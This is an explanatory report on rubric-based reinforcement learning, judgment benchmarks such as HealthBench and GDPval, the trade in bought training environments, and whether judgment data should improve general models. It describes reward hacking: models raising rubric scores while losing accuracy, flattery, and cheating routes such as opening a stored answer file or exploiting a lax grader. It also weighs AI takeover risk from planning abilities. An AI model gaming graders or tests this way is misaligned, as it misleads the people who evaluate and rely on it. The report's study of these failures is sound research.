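A simpler reward is a single score from 1 to 10, given by the grader. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two on HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a small model on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
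| No rubric, one score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| No rubric, but a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics gave the largest improvement, but a reference answer alone gave about two-thirds as much. In all three rubric versions, the grader read the criteria and then gave one overall score. In the main experiments, this worked better than adding up weights, which is easier to inspect but depends on someone choosing the weights well.

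Training in those main experiments used other medical and science questions. Rubrics beat the plain 1-to-10 score by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because the questions have fixed answers.

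#### Research reports

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. They were worried that a fixed rubric would miss new facts and be easy to exploit, so theirs changed during training:

1. Before training, a model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria from what it finds.
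2. The model in training writes several reports on the question.
3. The rubric-writing model compares them and adds criteria for their strengths and weaknesses. It can add a penalty for a trick, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.
4. Software drops the new criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that separate them best.

RL raised the model's average on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's research agent. It also raised accuracy on short factual questions from 58.0% to 61.3%, although the RL stage used only long-form questions. In a shorter comparison, using one general rubric for every question left the average almost unchanged (54.7 before, 54.8 after) and lowered three of the four scores. Using rubrics based on search results raised the average to 56.7.

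About 5,000 of DR Tulu's RL questions came from users of OpenScholar, a literature-search assistant, and Search Arena, a site for comparing models that search the web. This is close to spillover, since DR Tulu was trained on questions people had asked other research tools. But DR Tulu is a specialized research agent rather than a general model, and the experiment didn't measure the effect of the users' questions.

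#### Research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta trained a 30-billion-parameter model to plan research (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025). A language model extracted goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan for each goal. A frozen copy of the model being trained graded the plans. It was given the criteria, which made grading easier than planning, and it also checked each part of a plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

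Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared a model's plans for 100 goals from before and after training. They preferred the plan from after training 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The trained model's plans were more thorough but often needlessly complicated, and they won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility.

Training on medical papers also improved research plans in machine learning by 15% and in a mix of quantitative sciences by 17.5%. Model graders produced those figures, and their verdicts on individual plans agreed only weakly with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30). The experiment tested transfer between fields, but not whether learning to plan studies makes a model better at other kinds of work, such as handling a customer's accounts.

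### Higher scores, worse answers

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + the grader's biases + random noise.

Graders' biases include a preference for long answers and flattery. Unlike luck in forecasting, these biases don't average out over many questions, so more training can teach the model to exploit them better.

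In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, trained a small model on medical and science questions. They then had three stronger models judge the grader's decisions again. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score kept rising while the judges' stricter score leveled off. Early in the medical run, all three judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. By the end, all three rejected 65%.

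The mistakes resembled the careless reading of the city memo. In about a third of cases, the grader gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. It also credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a passage because it was on the right topic. A stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, made the same kinds of errors, but about a seventh as many.

A better grader can't make up for a bad rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.1 points in completeness but lost 0.9 in factual correctness and 2.9 in conciseness.

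Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing the many ways it could mislead. In HealthBench, 76% of the weight in the physicians' rubrics is also on things to include.

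This result is hard to reconcile with the experts' approval of Goel's research plans. Mahmoud's judges were models, and people might have disagreed with them. Goel and colleagues also limited plans to 750 words, since longer plans meet more criteria by chance. They used the model from training step 100 because, after about step 120, the training score kept rising while the score from a stronger model did not. The general guidelines helped too. In a test with a smaller model, plans met 29.7% of criteria when training used both the guidelines and the specific rubrics, 20.9% with only the guidelines and 19.8% with only the rubrics.

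A stronger model is a useful check for a small lab, but the developer of the best model would need people to do the checking instead.

### Which judgment benchmarks have researchers trained on?

HealthBench is the clearest case. Ye, Yue and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 conversations outside the test's hardest subset. Its score on the hardest 1,000 rose from 0.147 to 0.500, above GPT-5's 0.462. The answers became more complete but also longer and less clear. The model had trained on thousands of rubrics in the same style as the test, so it had probably learned much of what HealthBench's physicians reward. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it knows more medicine than GPT-5.

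At least four other projects have used the benchmark this way, including the comparison by Gunjal and colleagues above. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports training on 4,000 of the conversations and testing on the rest, and *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps only the hardest subset for testing. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses the part of HealthBench that physicians agreed on most, because their agreement makes the reward more reliable.

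There is less evidence for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. OpenAI published 220 of its 1,320 tasks. *ARCANE* (2025) uses 175 of the public tasks for training and 44 for evaluation, but only for the narrow purpose of training an agent to write rubrics for other agents to follow.

OpenAI may have done something similar with a general model. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), it says that it "incrementally trained" an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval results could improve, and they did. The announcement doesn't specify the method or whether the training data included GDPval tasks, so OpenAI could have trained on other office work and used GDPval only to measure the result.

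Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University built about 16,700 tasks from real files and fine-tuned an open model on recorded attempts at them, as described in *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026). The model's GDPval score rose from 45.5 to 73.6. The paper also lists a score of 91.0 for Claude Opus 5, which shows that someone ran the test on Claude but not what Anthropic trained it on.

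All the confirmed cases involve open models in research projects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have said that they use HealthBench or GDPval tasks to train the general models they sell.

### Tests for calibration, clarity and flattery

A rubric can be written for a single memo, but some qualities matter in almost any advice. *Design Sketches* (2025), by the research group Forethought, proposes public tests of "epistemic virtue", meaning the habits that make an adviser trustworthy. The group, which studies how society might handle rapid AI progress, wants journalists and users to compare systems on these tests. It also wants developers to train toward them, on the principle that in AI "you get what you can measure".

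As rewards, most of these tests would invite reward hacking.

| Quality | Proposed test | Could it be a reward unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Score the model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule | Yes, if the questions resolve and the model can't choose which to answer |
| Resistance to flattery | Change the user's apparent opinion and see whether the answer changes | No: the same empty answer for everyone gets full marks |
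| Independence from its maker | Swap the company or ideology in a scenario and see whether the judgment changes | No, for the same reason |
| Clarity | Penalize hedging that hides a position; reward crisp summaries with traceable sources | No: it would pay to sound certain when the evidence is weak |
| Thoroughness | Reward coverage and detail that suit the request | No: a grader that likes long answers would reward padding |
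| Precision | List the claims a careful reader would take from an answer and check each against sources | Not quite: the model could play safe by saying very little |

(The tests are Forethought's. The last column considers how a model could exploit them.)

The flattery test shows what a developer could add. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance that a building project will finish late. Model A says 95% to users who expect a delay and 85% to users who don't. Model B says 50% to everyone. If the reward is 1 minus the difference between a model's answers to the two groups, A gets 0.90 because it flatters users, and B gets 1 even though its answer is useless.

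Suppose the developer averages that reward with the Brier reward used for forecasts. A's forecasts earn about 0.91 on average and B's earn 0.75, so the combined rewards are about 0.90 for A and 0.88 for B. A model that tells everyone 90% does best, with about 0.96. Even with the combined reward, the test needs care because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. If the user manages the project, her expectation of a delay should change the forecast.

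This repair works because the project will finish on a particular date. If a user asks whether her argument is good, no outcome can supply the second half of the reward. A developer would instead need an expert's verdict, or a grader that isn't shown what the user hopes to hear.

Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time so that developers can't tune a model too closely to one version. That makes them harder to exploit, but a new version with the same weakness would still reward the same trick.

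### The ground-truth problem

Even a good set of tests doesn't establish whether the advice is right. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that developers can make fairly useful tools without solving this problem, by relying on the general good sense of existing models. They run into trouble when they want excellent tools but have no way to recognize excellence. Coding agents improved quickly partly because developers can check whether a program works.

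The hardest case Forethought discusses is conceptual research, such as working out what a confusing question means. People reading an explanation are poor at telling whether it clarifies the question or merely satisfies them. Training that rewards explanations people find helpful may therefore favor persuasive explanations over correct ones.

Weak training methods would just produce a mediocre tool. Forethought is more worried about methods strong enough to produce an impressive tool that misleads people in ways they can't detect. AI graders could make this worse, since the first grader's errors might grow as models trained on its grades become graders themselves.

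The experiments partly support the worry. Mahmoud and colleagues' model became less accurate while its rubric score rose, and its errors would be hard for a patient to spot. But in Ye, Yue and colleagues' experiment, a model that trained on its own grades did not become a worse grader by the physicians' standard. That result is reassuring, but it comes from one short run in medicine, where the physicians had already written the criteria, so it is weaker evidence about a long series of models in a field where nobody can write such criteria.

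#### How much can forecasts and experts anchor?

Forethought itself expects forecasting to be easier, except for questions that take decades to resolve. Parts of other work can be checked too. The grader of the city memo can look up the traffic figures today, and a year later the developer can score the memo's predicted probability that traffic would fall. Only the recommendation and the treatment of objections depend entirely on judgment.

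Mixing the two kinds of check seems to help. The Tencent and Fudan researchers compared choosing 1,000 recorded attempts for training by programmatic checks, by a model's grades, and by the average of both. Choosing by the average produced the best model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a similar result for RL on a mix of open-ended questions and problems with known answers. But a model could learn to get every figure right and still give bad recommendations.

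Experts can help with judgments that have no checkable answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that fit people's choices between reports. When used to reward research agents, these rubrics worked better than general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5.

Having experts evaluate everything would take too much time. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts spent 225 hours evaluating 100 pairs of plans, with three experts per pair. The study's machine-learning training set has 6,872 goals, and the model writes eight plans for each. At the same pace, evaluating every plan once, with one expert per plan, would take about 20,600 hours, or ten years of full-time work. Forethought expects such demands on experts' time to matter more as AI takes over the rest of development. A developer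 can more realistically have experts check a sample and stop training when their verdicts start to differ from the grader's.

Expert approval can also be wrong. Goel's experts had 45 minutes to compare two plans that nobody carried out. They could notice a missing control group, but they couldn't know whether a plan's central idea would work.

Forethought recommends starting now to collect data that takes human time to produce, such as many people's judgments about what wise decisions look like, or recordings of researchers' discussions as they work. More computing power later won't necessarily make up for missing data.

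## How is professional work turned into training environments for sale?

An AI developer that wants its model to do office work can buy practice tasks from companies that pay professionals to write them, rather than wait for logs from office workers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who work at these suppliers or at the laboratories that train models. The interviewees described a trade that began with math and coding and was expanding into office routines such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets.

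Brendan Foody runs Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of training environments. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he divides an environment into three parts. The *world* is an imaginary company's messages, documents and spreadsheets. The *apps* are working copies of programs such as Salesforce. The *tasks* are prompts, each with a way to score the result.

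### From an analyst's job to a graded task

One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which financial professionals use to look up prices and company accounts. The model has to find the five-year compound annual growth rate for a list of companies.

A supplier could start with a former equity analyst who compared the sales growth of six medical-device makers for a client. She writes down what her boss asked for, which files she had and where junior colleagues went wrong. One of the six had sold a division, so the terminal showed its past sales both with and without that division.

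A professional outlines a training environment, or "world", and a language model fills in most of the emails and files. Lawyers working for Mercor built a legal world roughly this way, starting from a real project. Foody argues that people still have to write the tasks and scoring criteria, because a model listing its own mistakes might get half of them wrong.

Engineers meanwhile build the terminal, which has to respond to whatever the model does. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), many Chinese suppliers still sell a recording of one route through a task, so a model that tries another route may get no realistic response. The system also has to reset after each attempt, or the next attempt could start with the answers already in the spreadsheet. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many replicas are buggy sites carelessly generated with AI.

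The prompt asks for each company's growth rate, including the division it sold, and a ranking from fastest to slowest. The formula is

growth rate = (last year's sales / sales five years earlier)^(1/5) − 1.

If sales rose from $400 million to $640 million over five years, the compound annual growth rate is 9.9%. A model might wrongly divide the total growth of 60% by five and answer 12%. The grader can be a short program that compares each figure with the analyst's, allowing for rounding. If the boss also wants a recommendation, the grader needs a rubric as well. Huxiu reports that some tasks have more than 100 criteria.

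The supplier then looks for ways a model could cheat. The finished spreadsheet might still be in a folder that the model can open. The grader might accept a cell containing both 9.9% and 12%. If the grader checks only the ranking, a model can earn full marks with the wrong formula, because dividing every company's total growth by five leaves the order unchanged. Mercor runs ten attempts at a task, and software and people check whether each score matches the quality of the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees said it takes many rounds to make a grader robust. Even well-known tests have faults. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%, according to Huxiu.

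Last, the supplier adjusts the difficulty. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so a second expert has to solve it without seeing the answer. A very low success rate also wastes computing power. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, about 27% of groups of 64 attempts (0.98^64) would contain no success, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Foody prefers tasks that a model solves once or twice in 16 attempts. At one success in 16, fewer than 2% of groups of 64 would contain no success.

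### What 1,000 tasks cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 a task, with rare software tasks at $20,000. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives a price of about $20,000 for a replica of a simple website and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Such a copy would support hundreds of tasks, so its cost per task could be quite small.

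Training on the tasks can cost more than buying them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 of computing per task, which comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

They then assumed that a laboratory would use each task in five training runs, which gives $2,400. This was a projection for about a year ahead, and attempts averaged around 100,000 tokens when they wrote it in August 2025. They also used xAI's retail price for Grok 4, which is probably well above what xAI spends to run the model. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully made tasks, so it benefits if laboratories conclude that cheap ones waste computing power.

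Foody says Mercor trained an open model on 1,800 tasks for about $500,000 of computing, or $278 a task. That's a reasonable low estimate, since it covers one run on a model much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

| Cost for 1,000 tasks | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | $200,000 | $2 million |
| One replica application | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Computing | $280,000 (one run, at Mercor's rate) | $2.4 million (five runs, by Mechanize's projection) |
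| Total | $500,000 | $4.7 million |

Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If the $2,000 price is for non-exclusive sales, a laboratory would pay $8 million to $10 million for exclusive rights to the 1,000 most expensive tasks, before training on them.

Barber and Denain's prices date from around the beginning of 2026. Later that year, Foody gave $2,000 as an example price for a complex legal task and $50 to $10,000 as the full range per task. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin.

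Foody also said some laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such laboratory would pay $100 million a month, about what Mercor earned from all its customers in an average month in the first half of 2026. Orders that large must therefore be unusual or much cheaper per task.

### How big the trade has become

Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. By June, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. In November it raised money at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of a year earlier. The valuation of AfterQuery, a smaller supplier, rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according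 to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026). Surge, an older rival of Mercor's, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Huxiu.

These figures overstate the market for environments, because the companies also sell written examples, ratings and experts' time. The estimates for China have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* puts the six largest Chinese laboratories' yearly spending with American data companies at about $500 million, without a separate figure for environments. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) gives a lower figure for the whole Chinese budget for advanced training data, no more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), so the two estimates evidently count different things.

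The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. That is far less than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often a new supplier's first customer, while OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. OpenAI and xAI have also been hiring their own experts. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo doubts that the suppliers have any lasting advantage.

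### The same companies sell the tests

Suppliers can use a published test to advertise their training data. Mercor publishes APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The original version had 480 tasks, and the current one, which Harbor hosts, has 240. Mercor forbids training on either version, but its *Off-the-shelf data* offers 2,620 training tasks under the APEX-Agents name, 830 of them in finance. Mercor's catalog also includes training sets named after other organizations' tests, including OpenAI's GDPval.

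A developer can improve its score on the public test without seeing any of the questions. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports an experiment with 874 training tasks set in 50 worlds, none of which appear in APEX-Agents. After one pass through the training tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 nearly doubled the share of benchmark tasks it solved on its first attempt, from a starting point of 3.8%, but it still failed more than nine times out of ten. In the later run with 1,800 tasks, a newer version of the model improved from 4.7% to 26.6% in corporate law.

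As with HealthBench, some of the gain may come from learning what the supplier's experts like to see. Foody says the later run also improved results on GDPval, an OpenAI test. That is better evidence of general ability, although GDPval covers similar kinds of work. In one example from the first experiment, the untrained model approved a company's payouts to shareholders without checking them against ownership. The trained model read the tax code, recalculated the payments and found that one shareholder had received too much. Checking work this way is useful for almost any agent, but Mercor chose the example, so it may not be typical.

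Toloka, a rival supplier, reports a similar result in *Data your model hasn't seen*, which describes training an open model on 1,540 office tasks. On tasks kept out of training, the model consulted the company's knowledge base before making changes 81.5% of the time, up from 49.6%. Its score on an office automation benchmark rose by only 3.4 percentage points overall, but by 9.6 points in operations, one of the two areas that supplied most of the training tasks.

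For suppliers, benchmarks and training data are part of the same business. Foody explained that customers want to lead a particular leaderboard, and that Mercor can use what this is worth to them to work out a price and a number of tasks. Suppliers seem to get far more requests for RL than for benchmarking, so a company has good reason to publish a benchmark that makes developers want more training tasks. Huxiu's November report makes the more serious allegation that some Chinese data companies create a leaderboard, then sell developers practice sets from the same source and reword test questions to raise the developers' scores.

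Private tests can also influence what a supplier sells. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes building tests for businesses from their actual workflows, using the same experts and methods that serve AI laboratories. "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other," Foody writes. Mercor says it keeps the teams on custom projects separate and gives customers exclusive data, which should keep the test questions from reaching a laboratory. But Mercor's staff could learn from a bank's test which kinds of analysis models get wrong, and commission new tasks about them. To prevent this, a bank would need contract terms that cover what staff learn from the test as well as the bank's files.

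### Software companies as partners

A software company is well placed to build an environment around its own product. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think partners like these often help create environments or tasks, but don't know the details.

Salesforce and Zoom invested in Mercor, which sells imitations of Salesforce's software, in November 2026. The announcement doesn't mention any license or transfer of customer data, so the investment isn't evidence that Salesforce users' work has gone into training.

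Google already owns the programs that other laboratories have to copy. Kourabi and Patel think it is mostly a matter of time and internal politics before Google trains its Gemini models on how people use those programs. They also report that Google has made Gmail harder to copy by limiting automated access.

### Whose documents are they?

A replica needs realistic files, and the most realistic come from real companies. In October 2025, Foody said that banks such as Goldman Sachs might not want to supply data that could automate their business, so laboratories hire people who used to work there (a TechCrunch interview, copied by Infomarine). Mercor tells its contractors not to upload a former employer's documents. But some contractors still have day jobs, and Foody conceded that lapses were possible, according to another copy of the interview, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies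 won't share*.

OpenAI went further. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake, another supplier, were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that contractors had to supply the request that led to the work. OpenAI told them to remove confidential material first and gave them a tool for doing so. Storyboard18 reports lawyers' concern that this depends on contractors to recognize what is confidential. The terminal analyst, for example, could delete her client's name without realizing that the list of six companies reveals a planned takeover.

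Companies can also sell their own records. In *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI*, Mercor offers to pay businesses for messages, documents, customer records and code. The business chooses which systems to include, and Mercor copies the data once, masks more than 60 kinds of identifying detail and passes the result to an AI laboratory. When a startup closes, its founders may sell its records too. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports payments of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Huxiu, one Chinese buyer wants archives only from companies that had about 100 employees at their peak.

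| Source of the documents | Who agrees to the transfer | Who may not know about it |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's old files | The contractor | The employer and its clients |
| An operating company's records | The company | Employees and customers |
| A closed company's archive | The founders | Former employees and customers |

Mercor says that nobody can reverse its masking and that the data falls outside most privacy laws because it no longer contains personal information. It also promises to preserve "business context and structure". That context makes the data useful, but it could also let someone in the industry recognize a deal. Outsiders can't easily check how well the masking works.

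Storing so much data with one supplier also creates a security risk. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach in the spring of 2026 and hadn't resumed it by July. Huxiu reports that 4 terabytes of data leaked.

Records sold this way can include work done with an assistant. The analyst from the interest-rate example opted out of training, but her settings apply only to the assistant's copy of her 25% forecast. If she emails the forecast to her boss and the firm later sells its email, the forecast may reach an AI laboratory even though the assistant's maker shared nothing.

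### Can bought tasks replace logs?

Bought tasks have large advantages over an assistant's logs for teaching agents to do office work. Each task comes with a grader, while most logs include no assessment of the result. A laboratory can commission tasks in banking or law, where customers rarely share their data. The model can also attempt each task many times, and Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories save the logs of those attempts and reuse them in midtraining.

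One training team told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples are enough to make a model quite strong in a specialized field. At $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $20 million, which a large provider could afford but most makers of assistants could not. A small company is therefore more likely to depend on its own logs, as Cursor did when it trained its first models.

Logs are more useful for finding out what people want. An expert writing the terminal task specifies six companies and five years. A real user might ask how fast the medical-device business is growing, then say after seeing the answer that she meant only the companies that sell to hospitals. Someone who had never seen such conversations could easily commission 1,000 well-specified tasks and leave out the hardest part of the job, which is working out what the user wants. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people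 who design tasks need to know how customers actually use these tools.

Suppliers know this is a weakness. When Foody asks people what share of their work involves other people, most say 60% or 70%, but he guesses that only about 1% of tests measure how well a model works with others. Mercor plans to add simulated coworkers, who could change a request halfway through. The logs may lose some of their advantage as these simulations improve, but somebody still has to decide how the simulated coworkers behave, and real conversations are the obvious guide.

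Huxiu also points out that a supplier's environment stays as it was on the day someone copied it, so it can't show whether a decision worked out. A company's old records may show what an employee did, but they seldom show why. A log from a live assistant can at least connect a request with the user's later corrections, and sometimes with the result.

Some laboratories still pay for this kind of data. Huxiu, citing unnamed people in the industry, reports prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behavior, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work process. The founder of a profitable AI application asked a friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend advised him to give up the product and sell data. The founder was tempted, but Huxiu doesn't report a sale. The prices suggest that environments haven't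 made usage data worthless, though buyers may pay this much only for unusually detailed records.

A provider could hire forecasters to produce much of what a forecasting assistant's logs contain. If a forecaster earns $150 an hour and takes 15 minutes to correct a model's estimate, 5,000 corrections would cost $187,500. That is far more than the $2,000 in free tokens the nonprofit could get for sharing 5,000 forecasts, but little to a company that spends billions on computing. The provider could also choose the questions and ask the forecasters to explain every change. But the hired forecasters would not have the analyst's reasons for asking or know which of her questions affected a decision.

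## Is it good or bad for general models to learn from judgment data?

People who build tools for human judgment may disagree about whether they want their data to improve general models. The data includes forecasts, experts' corrections, verdicts on advice and the tests that contain them. Writers at Forethought think AI needs to become a better adviser soon, which makes such data worth collecting and training on. Others worry that an AI that has learned to forecast and plan for its users can also forecast and plan as an autonomous agent.

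### Understanding the world before building new technology

Lukas Finnveden makes the case in favor in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wants AI to get better at understanding and predicting the world (e.g. forecasting, policy development and philosophy) relative to building new technology (e.g. coding, AI research and robotics). New technology can cause accidents or help people do harm, and he suspects, but isn't confident, that better understanding would reduce those risks.

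He reasons that almost nobody with power wants human extinction or an AI takeover, so he expects most of the risk to come from "unforced errors", mistakes that better-informed people wouldn't make. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about AI takeover, he would more than halve his estimate of its probability.

Finnveden also has to explain how anyone could speed up understanding without speeding up building equally. He points out that people who build technology usually get clearer feedback from experiments and can rely more on precise mathematical models. They can also divide the work among specialists and worry less about political bias. He admits that all these differences have exceptions. Forecasting is a partial exception, because events eventually show which forecasts were good.

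He thinks measuring AI's "epistemic" abilities, meaning how well it works out what is true, helps advance them. A good benchmark can give developers a target for years, and it shows AI companies and governments what is becoming possible. He also proposed using AI to write forecasting questions and look up the outcomes, and noted that developers could use the questions for training as well as testing. Someone with this view would consider spillover from a forecasting test into a general model a success.

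In 2026, Forethought also used an argument about timing to support gathering judgment data and building training environments early. As AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power may be able to build strong advisory tools quickly, and the order in which abilities arrive could matter a lot. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* similarly argues that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it means a protective ability arrives before a dangerous one.

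Reasons to collect data don't by themselves justify giving it to a provider. Forethought would prefer the tools to come from organizations that are well funded and motivated by the public good, but admits they may be hard to find. Finnveden is more willing to work with AI companies, and even inside them. He expects them to have the best models when the most important decisions come up, and he especially wants them to decide well.

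He also cares about who can use what a model learns. An AI trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful methods and interesting ideas about the world, while its developer saw only predicted prices. He thinks a takeover becomes more likely if an AI can use its knowledge for its own goals better than people can use that knowledge for theirs. This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding forecasts only by their outcomes, which most published experiments do. Records in which experts explain their corrections might do more to make a model's reasoning useful to people.

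### Better forecasts, better plans

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a 2025 article by Zershaaneh Qureshi for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, makes the opposing argument most clearly. It warns that AI systems that excel at planning could disempower people, and that building great forecasting systems "might dangerously boost AI planning capabilities". The article still favors work on decision-making tools overall and treats this as a risk to manage.

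*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that AI systems capable of long-term planning are particularly dangerous, because any plan by an AI to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time. The paper also argues that AI systems benefit greatly from learning many different tasks, because they can combine what they learn in ways that narrow training doesn't allow. It doesn't discuss data from assistants, but this second argument suggests that training on judgment could help models with many other tasks.

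Forecasting is part of planning because an agent that compares two plans needs to estimate how likely each is to work. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes including forecasting in the training of general models for this reason. An agent advising on a new technology could estimate how competitors and regulators would respond. An AI scientist could estimate an experiment's chance of success before spending money on it, then learn from the result. Lee and colleagues don't measure this proposed benefit.

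Two related studies tested whether predicting outcomes helps AI systems complete tasks. In *Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (2026), a planning agent received forecasts of physical outcomes while working on 21 tasks. With one type of forecast, it solved 16 tasks instead of 10 in one run, and all 21 instead of 12 in another. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), a model learned to describe where a plan would lead and estimate its chance of success. On search and math tasks, this training worked better than the other methods tested.

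These results show that prediction helps agents, but the agents were predicting the effects of their own actions, which is very different from forecasting an election. *Internalizing the Future* also found that fine-tuning a model on examples of looking ahead taught it to imitate foresight without predicting well. To predict well, the model had to learn prediction in an earlier stage of training. A provider that fine-tuned a model on forecasters' written reasoning might likewise get a model that explains its plans convincingly but plans no better.

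It would be difficult to improve forecasters without also improving agents, because many advanced forecasters are agents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* places forecasting systems on a scale from fixed statistical models to research agents that search the open web.

#### Who gets the benefit?

80,000 Hours also warns that a group with better forecasting or negotiation tools could gain an illegitimate advantage and, in an extreme case, seize power. Forethought has a similar concern about people who use superior information to gain money or influence, then use those gains to stay ahead. Spillover could contribute to this, since the product maker supplies the data but the provider trains the model and decides who may use it. The benefit spreads if the provider sells the improved model widely, but if it keeps the model to itself for six months, it has an advantage over the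 people whose judgments helped train it.

The people who use a forecasting assistant might also lose work. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander predicts that AI will replace human stock analysts if its forecasting keeps improving at the current rate. Forethought worries that people who depend on AI tools will gradually lose their own critical reasoning. Neither argues that an assistant's records would hasten either change, but they could. When the analyst in the earlier example changes 35% to 25% and explains why, she records the part of the job that the assistant couldn't do. With enough such records, a model could learn to make the correction itself. That would be a failure if the product is meant to keep people capable of making good decisions, though not if it is only meant to produce them.

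80,000 Hours has several replies to the worry about dangerous abilities. Any extra excitement about AI would be tiny compared with the billions of dollars already going into it. People can choose safer projects that don't involve strategic planning, such as fact-checking. And if the tools greatly improve society's decisions, that could justify some acceleration of dangerous abilities. The first reply also weakens the case for training on judgment data, because a project too small to hasten dangerous AI may also be too small to make a general model noticeably wiser.

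### An illustrative model

A small model can show which disagreements matter most. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Let the value of sharing a dataset with a provider be

value = T(va − wb) − c.

- *a* is how much the dataset improves the general model's advice, and *b* is how much it improves agents' ability to act alone, both in points on some test.
- *v* is the benefit of one more point of advice for a year, and *w* is the harm from one more point of agents' ability for a year.
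- *T* is how many years earlier the provider gets the improvement than it would have otherwise.
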